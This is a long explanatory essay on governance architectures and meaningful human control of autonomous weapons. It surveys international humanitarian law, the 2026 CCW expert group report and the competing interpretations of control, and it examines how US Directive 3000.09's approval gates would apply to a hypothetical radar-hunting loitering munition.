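# Governance Architectures and Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons

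## Autonomous weapons and the call for human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Navies and armies have used some for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. As engineers extend autonomy to other tasks, many states and organisations have demanded that people, and not only machines, effectively determine the use of force, which is usually called meaningful human control. Supporters disagree about what it requires, and no general treaty imposes it by name.

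### What the weapons do, and where people come in

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, is a defensive example. When the crew expects a missile attack, it switches the gun to automatic mode. The radar then finds and tracks approaching objects, a computer checks their speed and course against preset criteria, and the gun fires at whatever meets them. A missile that skims the waves may leave the crew a minute or less between detection and impact. By the mid-2010s at least 30 countries had defences with a similar mode, largely because of similarly short response times.

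The British Brimstone missile is an offensive weapon. In its original mode, an aircraft launches it towards an area where the crew expects armoured vehicles. The missile scans the ground with radar, compares the echoes with a stored profile of an armoured vehicle, and steers into a match. The crew sets in advance where the search begins and ends, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no match. Nobody needs to have seen the vehicle it hits. British rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to choose each target, so the Royal Air Force bought a version for use there with an added laser seeker, which allowed someone to mark the exact vehicle.

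Many missiles home in on a target by themselves after a person has picked it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) classifies these "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous, because they engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in the law of armed conflict, draws a similar line. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting, identifies selecting and attacking targets as the "critical functions". Autonomy in other functions, such as a drone flying itself home, raises few of the same concerns.

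The human role around these functions takes three main forms:

- **Approving each attack.** The software may find and propose a target, but the weapon does not fire until an operator agrees. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop".
- **Intervening only.** The weapon attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it: a human "on the loop". Phalanx in automatic mode works like this, if the crew is quick enough.
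- **Acting only before launch.** People choose the area, the time and the type of target, and after that they can change nothing. The original Brimstone mode is an example.

The three arrangements differ in what happens when a person does nothing. If each attack needs approval, an inattentive operator prevents the attack. If the operator can only intervene, the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. In the third arrangement, the operator's attention after launch has no effect on the weapon. These arrangements are not ranked from most control to least. An operator with ten seconds to approve a dot on a screen may know far less about the target than a commander (the person who authorises the weapon's use and sets the mission's limits) who has studied an empty stretch of sea for a day.

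### What the law already requires

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, apply to every attack. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm excessive. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these precautions in detail.

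A person who uses an autonomous weapon makes these judgements some time before the strike, without knowing exactly what the circumstances will be when it happens. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which can be a lawful target until the soldiers get off. A weapon launched an hour earlier may arrive after they have left. The ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their status does not change in this way.

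The law does not clearly require a person to choose each individual target. Sari (2026), a study of the duty to verify targets when a machine selects them, treats selection as a process in which operational and legal criteria narrow a pool of candidates in stages. On that account, even a truly autonomous weapon automates only part of target selection, because people have already done some of the narrowing. The ICRC wants new restrictions, but its delegate told UN talks in Geneva that existing law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, according to an automatic transcript of the debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). In the ICRC's view, the law requires people to control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. The advance settings of a Brimstone could in principle meet that requirement,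 provided the crew knows enough about what else is in the area.

### From a campaign phrase to UN language

A small British organisation, Article 36, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate. The organisation is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires parties to check the legality of a new weapon before use, usually called a weapons review. British ministers had been assuring Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. In an April 2013 policy paper, Article 36 responded that the government needed to say what kind of control it meant, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" matters because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in an attack but controls very little of it.

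That same month a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold expert discussions on the subject, and by the first meeting, in May 2014, delegates were using Article 36's phrase. The CCW, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

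That group replaced "meaningful" with vaguer words that more governments could accept. By 2025 the working draft spoke of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations what they understood by this term. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reprinted his question about whether it acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. If it does, a person who acts only before launch may be enough to meet the requirement.

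The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood that December, went on to list what states *should* do to ensure this judgement and control. (LAWS is the UN abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The main measures were these:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
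- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time;
- make timely deactivation possible, or build in a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. Most apply before launch or are built into the weapon's design, and they are fairly close to how a cautious air force would use a Brimstone.

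### The report of 4 September 2026

The group finished its work in Geneva in the first week of September 2026, reaching consensus after a decade of talks on a text about what lethal autonomous weapons are and what should govern them. With the text still open on Friday evening, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) is therefore dated 4 September, while AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 countries agreed on Saturday.

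Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Before the adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of these words, which is recorded in the United Nations transcript. Under that understanding, a weapon belongs to the category because of what it is capable of doing, and a state cannot exclude it by saying that it designed the weapon for something else.

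The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". It covers a group that the personnel behind the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, but not a class of targets from which the system picks the objects to strike. The exception would therefore cover a Brimstone missile fired at a tank column that the crew has found, but not the same missile sent to search a valley for any tank. This is slightly at odds with a definition that otherwise depends on what a system can do, because the hardware is identical in both cases.

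The lawyer Aurel Sari raises a different difficulty in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded a military weather station that only supplies a missile battery with data. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network where one sensor spots a target, another node confirms it and a third fires, the parts that make up "the weapon" may change from one attack to the next. States might then have to review sensors and analysis software as if they were weapons. This is a practical problem for anyone designing controls, because a limit on the missile does little if the target is chosen elsewhere in the network.

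The wording on human control changed late, from "human judgement and control" in drafts to "control and human judgement" in the final text. In the United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate explained that the older phrase, read as a single concept, could suggest continuing human control while the weapon operates. Israel wanted room for judgement that people exercise through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Singapore objected for similar reasons to a proposal that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation. Its delegate said a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully against a threat that arrives within seconds. Greece, Canada and other delegations preferred the original order but accepted the change for the sake of consensus.

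A week later, In den Bosch summarised the outcome in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, for the committee preparing the CCW's review conference. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. It specifies how people exercise both and lists measures for doing so. It also contains steps to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. Other provisions cover responsibility and accountability.

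It is unclear how much the report's words on human control bind states. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that these words "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law) and do not require constant direct control at every phase. It read paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Russia told the preparatory committee that human control is important and that each state should decide on its forms and methods. A government can hold either view and still endorse the report, so the consensus does not show agreement on what control requires.

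The group also dropped some firmer language during the talks. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph against manufacturing or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The July draft had already dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature, and it had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC asked for both in August but still called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Norway's delegate, in another United Nations transcript, called the compromise "a razor-thin landing zone". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly concluded that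 the adopted text fell short of the progress made in the talks but was still enough to start from.

### The November conference, and what "compliant" can mean

The report left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 November. Support for a treaty looked broad. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in late October, and that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed negotiations, with a draft protocol to follow by 2028. During the conference the campaigners published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but according to Jurist, a legal news service, that count includes states that were merely open to negotiating one.

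The consensus rule made these numbers matter less. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the mandate changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold plainly wanted a treaty, but Jurist's account of the result agrees with his. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss presidency called this a significant step forward. The ICRC, which had issued a statement on *Autonomous weapons* (2026) during the conference urging states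 to preserve meaningful human control, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

When a ministry or manufacturer describes an autonomous weapon as compliant, the meaning depends on the standard it has in mind. Humanitarian law binds every party to an armed conflict and requires each use of the weapon to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. Parties to Additional Protocol I must also carry out a weapons review, but Turkey and the United States, among others, are not parties. A weapon can also satisfy a national policy, such as the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, which binds that country's own forces and which its government can rewrite. It can match the September 2026 elements, which are for now an agreed description of good practice. But nobody can certify today that a weapon meets a general legal standard of meaningful human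 control, because states have not adopted one. Anyone who claims that a weapon provides such control has to say which interpretation they are using.

### The question

Without an agreed standard, much of the practical work has gone into governance architectures, the combinations of rules, roles, technical limits, monitoring and reviews through which an armed force tries to keep a weapon under human control. The measures in the December 2025 draft roughly outline one such architecture, most of which is fixed before the mission starts. Under dynamic governance, the architecture also changes what the weapon may do as conditions or the measured quality of human control change. For example, if a drone loses its data link or its operator has too many alerts to read, the system might withdraw the drone's permission to attack and allow it only to observe.

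The attraction is that permission to use force would depend on whether someone is actually in a position to control it. The worry is that an armed force could log every approval, respect every limit and run every review while no person made any real difference to whom the weapon struck. Bangladesh's delegate came close to this point in September when he said that indirect control should not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

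It therefore matters whether an architecture can deliver control credibly. Any government can promise that its weapons will stay under human control, as British ministers did in 2013. A credible claim needs evidence that would look different if operators had no real control, such as a record of them refusing bad recommendations and not only approving them. It also has to persuade people who have reason to doubt it, including rival states that will never see the software. Can any governance architecture, fixed or dynamic, meet that standard for a weapon that selects its own targets?

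## What the requirement could demand

Whether a governance architecture keeps a weapon under meaningful human control depends on what such control requires, and there are at least four views on that. Article 36 wants a human judgement about each individual attack. The ICRC wants limits on an autonomous weapon's targets and on where and for how long it operates. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask whether the weapon responds to human reasons and whether someone can answer for what it does. The United States and some scholars think lawful use under a responsible commander is enough.

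These views can give different answers about the same mission. Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a small drone with a built-in warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It searches 20 square kilometres for enemy radars by listening for radio signals that match a stored library. If it finds none within two hours, it destroys itself. The commander expects jamming, so the munition flies without a data link and nobody can watch it or call it back. The area is farmland with a village and a main road. None of the works discussed below addresses this exact case, so the verdicts here come from applying their tests to it.

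### A judgement about each attack

Article 36's original demand concerned "individual attacks". Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), explained to the delegates in Geneva what this would involve. (Richard Moyes ran Article 36, and Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University.) They start from the premises that force without any human control is unacceptable and that merely pressing a button does not count as control. They then list four elements of control:

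- predictable, reliable and transparent technology, so that a user can find out why it acted as it did;
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting in which it will operate;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard, so that identifiable people face consequences for what they did or failed to do.

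The focus on attacks comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that people must exercise judgement attack by attack, at the tactical level. A general who orders the destruction of every air defence along a front has not made that judgement for the officers below. A weapon also may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

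Roff and Moyes argue against simply requiring weapons to comply with the law, because the word "attack" can be interpreted broadly. One attack can include several strikes on several objects, and no rule settles how far apart the objects may be or how long the attack may last. An armed force with a weapon that searches for targets for a week could call the whole week one attack, and a single legal judgement at the start would then cover everything the weapon hit. Roff and Moyes want the control requirement to prevent this.

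The same uncertainty about "attack" makes it unclear whether the radar mission meets the requirement. If the commander knows that one air-defence battery is hiding in the farmland, the search and the strike look like a single attack on that battery. If the commander only hopes to find a target, the judgement at launch has to cover radars that nobody has located, in surroundings that nobody has considered. Roff and Moyes also require the user to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and a radar on a truck doing 30 kilometres an hour can cross the whole area in ten minutes. The missing data link also counts against the mission but may not rule it out, since they would accept timely intervention by "another system, process, or human", which a self-destruct timer might partly provide.

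Human Rights Watch argued for a stricter requirement at a UN consultation in May 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's summary, it said people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before", because proportionality requires someone to weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage as both change. The radar mission would not meet this requirement once the munition was operating on its own.

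Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, calls this kind of standard a ban in disguise. He points out that it would also forbid missile defences that have been in service for decades, and perhaps ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads over an area. This is a good objection to the Human Rights Watch position. It is less clearly a good objection to Roff and Moyes, whom Wood puts in the same group. They want to stop autonomy in selecting and attacking targets from becoming normal, but none of their four elements requires a person to approve each strike.

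### Limits on the hunt

The ICRC's approach depends less on where one attack ends and the next begins. For the ICRC, control over a weapon's effects means that users can "anticipate, direct and limit" them. Its delegate said in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, that states should ban the weapons that are hardest to control and restrict all the others. The working paper that the ICRC (2026) presented for the same session recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and confining the rest to objectives that are military by nature. The delegate also asked for limits on the number of engagements, as well as on area and duration.

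People are harder to specify as targets than vehicles are. A fighter who surrenders or collapses from a wound gains protection at that moment, and a sensor may not register the change. Software can also misidentify people. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), from the Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21, gives the example of software trained to spot soldiers with rifles. If it has instead learned to look for people holding long, stick-like objects, it may attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch.

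Limits of this kind help only if the weapon behaves as its users expect. In another United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate noted that the draft asked people to determine, from the anticipated effects, that an attack would be lawful. The delegate argued that they could do that only if the weapon's behaviour was predictable, and that their conclusion was worth something only if the weapon behaved that way reliably. Investigators would also need traceability and explainability to establish afterwards who was responsible. According to Hankyoreh 21, Turkey replied that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that it was not asking for *absolute* predictability. The final report dropped the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

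Checking the radar mission starts with its signal library. An air-defence radar is military by nature, but a civilian airport's radar that the air force has borrowed is a military objective only because of its current use. A library that includes the airport radar therefore breaks the ICRC's rule. The munition may well kill the soldiers inside a radar truck, but it is still not a weapon aimed at people, because it targets the truck's signal.

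The limits of 20 square kilometres and two hours do not by themselves determine whether the munition meets the requirement. The ICRC's delegate noted that the draft measures contained no maximum area or duration. The commander has to be able to anticipate what the munition might hit, and the village makes that difficult. A radar truck can park beside a house, and a seeker that detects only radio signals will not detect the house. Over open sea, the same limits would probably be adequate. The lack of a link is also a problem because the ICRC's 2021 position called for effective human supervision and timely intervention. The December 2025 draft was more lenient and accepted a self-destruct mechanism as an alternative to deactivation.

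Human Rights Watch distrusts approving weapons for use in unpopulated areas. It told the May 2025 consultation that weapons spread and get misused once they exist, so a munition that a navy buys for the open sea may end up over a town. This is a fair warning about limits that exist only in a commander's orders, but it has less force against limits built into the hardware.

### Tracking and tracing

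Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 account builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Applied to machines, the theory gives two conditions, which Wood quotes and criticises. The *tracking* condition requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person's proper moral understanding. In practice, someone involved in designing or using the weapon has to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for what it does.

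One way to test for tracking is to ask whether the weapon would still strike if a good reason not to strike arose. Suppose a radar truck stops beside the village school. If the planners stored the school's coordinates as a forbidden zone, the munition will not attack the truck, and to that extent it tracks their reasons. But if the truck is on the main road and an ambulance pulls up beside it, the munition will not respond to the change. It therefore fails the tracking condition for any reason that arises after launch and that nobody foresaw.

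Tracing depends on the people involved. The mission meets this condition if a particular commander knows which radars the seeker confuses, has studied the area and accepts the strike as their own act. It fails if the commander knows the weapon only from sales material, or if several officers each assumed that another had checked. A weapon can easily meet the tracking condition or the tracing condition without meeting both. For example, a well-designed weapon might track reasons well, but if its crew doesn't understand it, there may still be nobody who could answer for its actions.

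Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons will not meet the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings. This conclusion partly depends on what counts as "the system". The munition alone responds to almost no moral reasons, but a system that also includes its planners, legal advisers and commander responds to many, at least until launch. A governance architecture can be seen as an attempt to make the whole organisation track reasons that the machine cannot.

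Wood thinks that tracking is too strict a requirement. His example is his office thermostat, which keeps the room at the 72°F he sets. If a visiting colleague needs more warmth because of a medical condition, that is a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat does not respond to it. Yet the thermostat remains under Wood's control, even if he can only adjust it early in the morning, and any fault for forgetting the visitor is his. He adds that international law nowhere requires weapons to track reasons, because it addresses people. He is right about the law, but the thermostat example shows only that *control* in the everyday sense does not need tracking. Campaigners added "meaningful" because they thought everyday control was too little when the machine could kill someone.

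### Lawful use under a responsible commander

The United States has objected to the word "control". *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute for the law of war, traces this position to a Defense Department directive. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the mission. In the March 2026 talks, American delegates proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care".

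They argue that humanitarian law already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that controlling the weapon is only one way to comply with those rules. They also worry that a fixed threshold would hold back American forces while their adversaries ignored it. On this approach, the radar mission can be acceptable without a data link. That depends mainly on whether the armed force tested the munition realistically and reviewed its legality, and whether the commander made an honest and careful assessment with the information available. The village still matters, as the Lieber Institute article suggests that a loitering munition in a complex urban setting may need more live human input than a defence against incoming drones.

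Wood reaches a similar practical conclusion by a different route. He accepts that autonomous weapons should be under meaningful human control, and argues that people can have it even over a weapon they cannot supervise or recall after launch. He starts with the weapon's physical limits, since a short-range weapon cannot reach a distant city and one that carries only a grenade cannot destroy a tall building. Users then choose where and when to send it, with its weaknesses in mind. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it in farmland only at night, when farmers are at home. Finally, users set the target profile.

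Each choice narrows the possible outcomes until they are close to what the weapon's users want. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Wood holds that people need to control the policy loop. He calls a weapon that carries out their choices "will-extending" and a system to which they hand over the choice itself "will-offloading". He compares autonomous weapons with anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery, none of which requires supervision until impact. But he excludes weapons that keep learning during a mission, because their users could not know at launch what rules the weapons would apply.

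The radar mission passes Wood's test fairly easily. If the seeker confuses air-defence radars with weather radars, the commander needs to pick an area that has no weather radars. The commander needs to take similar care with the village, perhaps by moving the search area away from it.

On Wood's account, even a reckless commander can have meaningful human control. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control criminally. This is consistent, but almost all of the ICRC's concerns are about a weapon's effects, including where the bullets land. Wood also assumes that states and manufacturers act in good faith, since no rule will matter to those who do not. But many governments will follow a rule if they think others are following it, or if they expect to be caught breaking it, and a control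 requirement would make the most difference to them.

Changing the mission shows which facts each test depends on:

| Version of the mission | Judgement about each attack | Limits on the hunt | Tracking and tracing | Responsible command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desert, military radars only, no data link | Passes if the search counts as one attack | Probably passes | Probably passes, because few reasons to hold fire can arise | Passes |
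| Town, no data link | Fails, because the commander's information goes stale | Fails, because the commander cannot limit the effects | Fails tracking | Under control for Wood, but perhaps unlawful |
| Town, with an operator who sees the target and can abort | Passes if the operator has time to judge | May pass, if the operator can keep the harm within limits | Passes if the operator notices the reason to stop | Easier to justify |

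Human Rights Watch would probably reject even the desert version. The differences among the other positions in the table affect how to design a governance architecture. An engineer would have to spend money on communications and fresh intelligence to satisfy Roff and Moyes, but could satisfy Wood without a data link by spending it on testing the seeker and training commanders.

### How states agreed on words and not on meaning

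States with different views on human control supported the same wording. At the May 2025 consultation, according to Reaching Critical Will, Australia, Austria, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and others supported the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Austria would have preferred the word "meaningful" and held that people need control during both development and engagement. Australia accepted the phrase as a compromise but agreed with the United States that the law contains no separate requirement of human control.

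States disagreed on how "control" differs from "judgement". South Africa used "control" to mean direct operation of the weapon, with a person overseeing the whole targeting process, and "judgement" to mean the higher-level decision about whether and how to use it. Australia's definition of control included testing, design and preset parameters. A weapon that nobody can contact after launch could therefore be under control by Australia's definition but not by South Africa's.

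The drafting made it easier for both to agree. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* noted that in early 2026 the chair moved the phrase from the section on existing humanitarian law to the section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Governments could then accept it without admitting that the law already required it. The late change to "control and human judgement" in the September 2026 report left more room for interpretation. According to Hankyoreh 21, Portugal and Pakistan resisted the new word order because a reader might conclude that a machine could supply the "control" without any human involvement. The British delegate, by contrast, said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need, according to the United Nations transcript.

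The ICRC said that all the listed practical measures, such as limits on targets and area, were required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. Canada said in the same debate that it did not regard the measures as existing obligations or as ones that must all be met together, so a government that takes its view can choose among them.

Besides stating that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard, Turkey recorded in the United Nations transcript that it accepted the report's text as a "technical reference". Turkey takes every "must" in the report to refer to obligations that a state already has. It also said that its consent did not acknowledge the wording as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. These statements do not change the report for other states, but Turkey can point to them if another government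 later cites the report as proof that Turkey accepted a duty of human control.

China's delegates use the phrase "meaningful human control" freely, but Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes how little China would prohibit in its name. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning only weapons that have all five of these traits: they are lethal, they are fully autonomous with no possibility of human intervention, nobody can terminate them, their effects are indiscriminate, and they evolve in an uncontrolled way. It is hard to think of a weapon that meets this definition and that any armed force would want to buy. The radar munition is lethal and nobody can intervene, but the ban would not cover it because it destroys itself after two hours and does not learn. China would ask only for "appropriate" human involvement, which Mako thinks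 is closer to supervision than to human approval of every targeting decision.

### Whether the phrase is too vague to enforce

Some lawyers doubt that the requirement can work as a rule because it has so many meanings. Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), traces this problem to Article 36's 2013 paper. In one place the paper treats meaningful human control as something the British government should define and commit to, and in another as the test of which weapons the government should never develop.

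In 2024, a report by the UN Secretary-General tried to be more specific by listing elements that states had proposed, including the ability to change a weapon's objectives and to interrupt or deactivate it. Zamani objects to this too, because such a list does not account for the differences between systems. Nobody can call back a munition once it is searching for a target, yet responsibility for it is relatively easy to establish because a person launched it. Software that plans whole military operations may leave a much longer gap between a human decision and its result. He concludes that the concept works better as a guide for weapons reviews and safeguards in development than as a test for soldiers in battle. Russia and the United States have also complained of vagueness, though both have other reasons for opposing the requirement.

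One reply is that law is full of terms like this. Courts have applied the standard of "reasonable" care for generations and have defined it mostly through the cases they decided. Humanitarian law forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions without giving a number for either. Roff and Moyes say that "meaningful" was never supposed to define the required control by itself, and that it mainly signals that policymakers still have to do so. At the May 2025 consultation, Article 36 similarly called the phrase an "overarching shorthand" that more specific rules would give substance to. Austria suggested an annex with examples of good practice.

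The example of "reasonable" is a good answer to the claim that a vague standard cannot be law, but it does less to show that anyone could enforce a requirement of meaningful human control. "Reasonable" became usable because injured people sued, judges heard evidence from both sides, and the decisions were public. Military strikes seldom reach a court, and much of the evidence is secret. Practice can also weaken a standard, as Roff and Moyes fear will happen to "attack". If armed forces regularly send munitions to search for two hours out of contact and nobody objects, that may come to count as meaningful human control. For now, the officials most likely to apply the standard to a real weapon work for the government that wants to field it.

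## Approval before a weapon is fielded

In the United States, a weapons programme must pass an approval gate, meaning that it cannot proceed until those officials have signed. Approval gates are the oldest kind of governance architecture for autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, created this one in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the Department of Defense's revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is public and fairly detailed, so anyone can work out how it would apply to a hypothetical weapon, such as the previous section's radar-hunting munition, which searches farmland by itself and has no data link.

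### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It covers the radar munition but excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

Whether the munition needs senior approval depends on who selects the target. The directive makes much the same distinction as the UN group's exception. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has picked the particular targets or group of targets, but not if the operator has picked only a general class. A munition sent to find whatever radars match its signal library is therefore autonomous.

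Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

Phalanx fits the second category, but the radar munition fits none, because it searches for targets. The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment, so an autonomous weapon that attacks people needs senior approval. The directive does not forbid such weapons, although the ICRC would like them banned.

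The exemptions depend on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, whereas the understanding that the UN group recorded in September 2026 depends on what the weapon can do. Under the directive, the Army could buy the radar munition, declare that crews would fire it only at batteries they had already located, and avoid the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a real example of a weapon used with less autonomy than it is capable of. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether to strike, so in practice the drone is semi-autonomous.

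Under the directive, commanders in the field may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption without specific approval, and acquisition officials must ensure that programmes document each exemption. However, the service that owns the weapon first judges whether to submit it. An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, created in 2023, advises on this when a service asks.

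The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can also shift during an attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks, or whether doing so would make them an autonomous weapon that senior officials have not reviewed.

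### Two rounds of signatures

A weapon that needs the senior review goes through it twice, before "formal development" and again before fielding. For major programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering a product. Research and early prototypes can go ahead without the review. Fielding means any operational use outside tests, exercises and experiments, so it includes a prototype that troops take into combat, regardless of how the Pentagon bought it.

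| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and doctrine allow for it |
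| Testing | Plans for realistic tests | Results under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | A design that makes them rarer and less harmful | Working safeguards, and monitoring for changes in the surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

In the first round, the officials also check that the weapon can finish its attack within the time and area its users intend. If it cannot, it has to stop or get more input from the operator. The radar munition has no link, so it can only stop, and its two-hour timer helps it pass this check. The risk to the village is harder to review. The officials must verify that the design and the planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target, "consistent with commander and operator intent". They could reasonably sign because the plan keeps the munition away from villages, but they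 cannot check whether a commander will follow that plan two years later.

The testing rules also apply to exempt weapons. Testers have to test the weapon against an enemy who adapts to it, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. For the radar munition, the tests would presumably include decoy transmitters, weather radars and crews who switch off their radars when they hear it coming.

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Weighing failures against the mission is sensible up to a point, since a weapon could avoid every unintended attack by never firing. But the directive sets no figure, so a reader cannot tell whether hitting the wrong radar in one attack out of a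 hundred would be acceptable, or in one out of ten.

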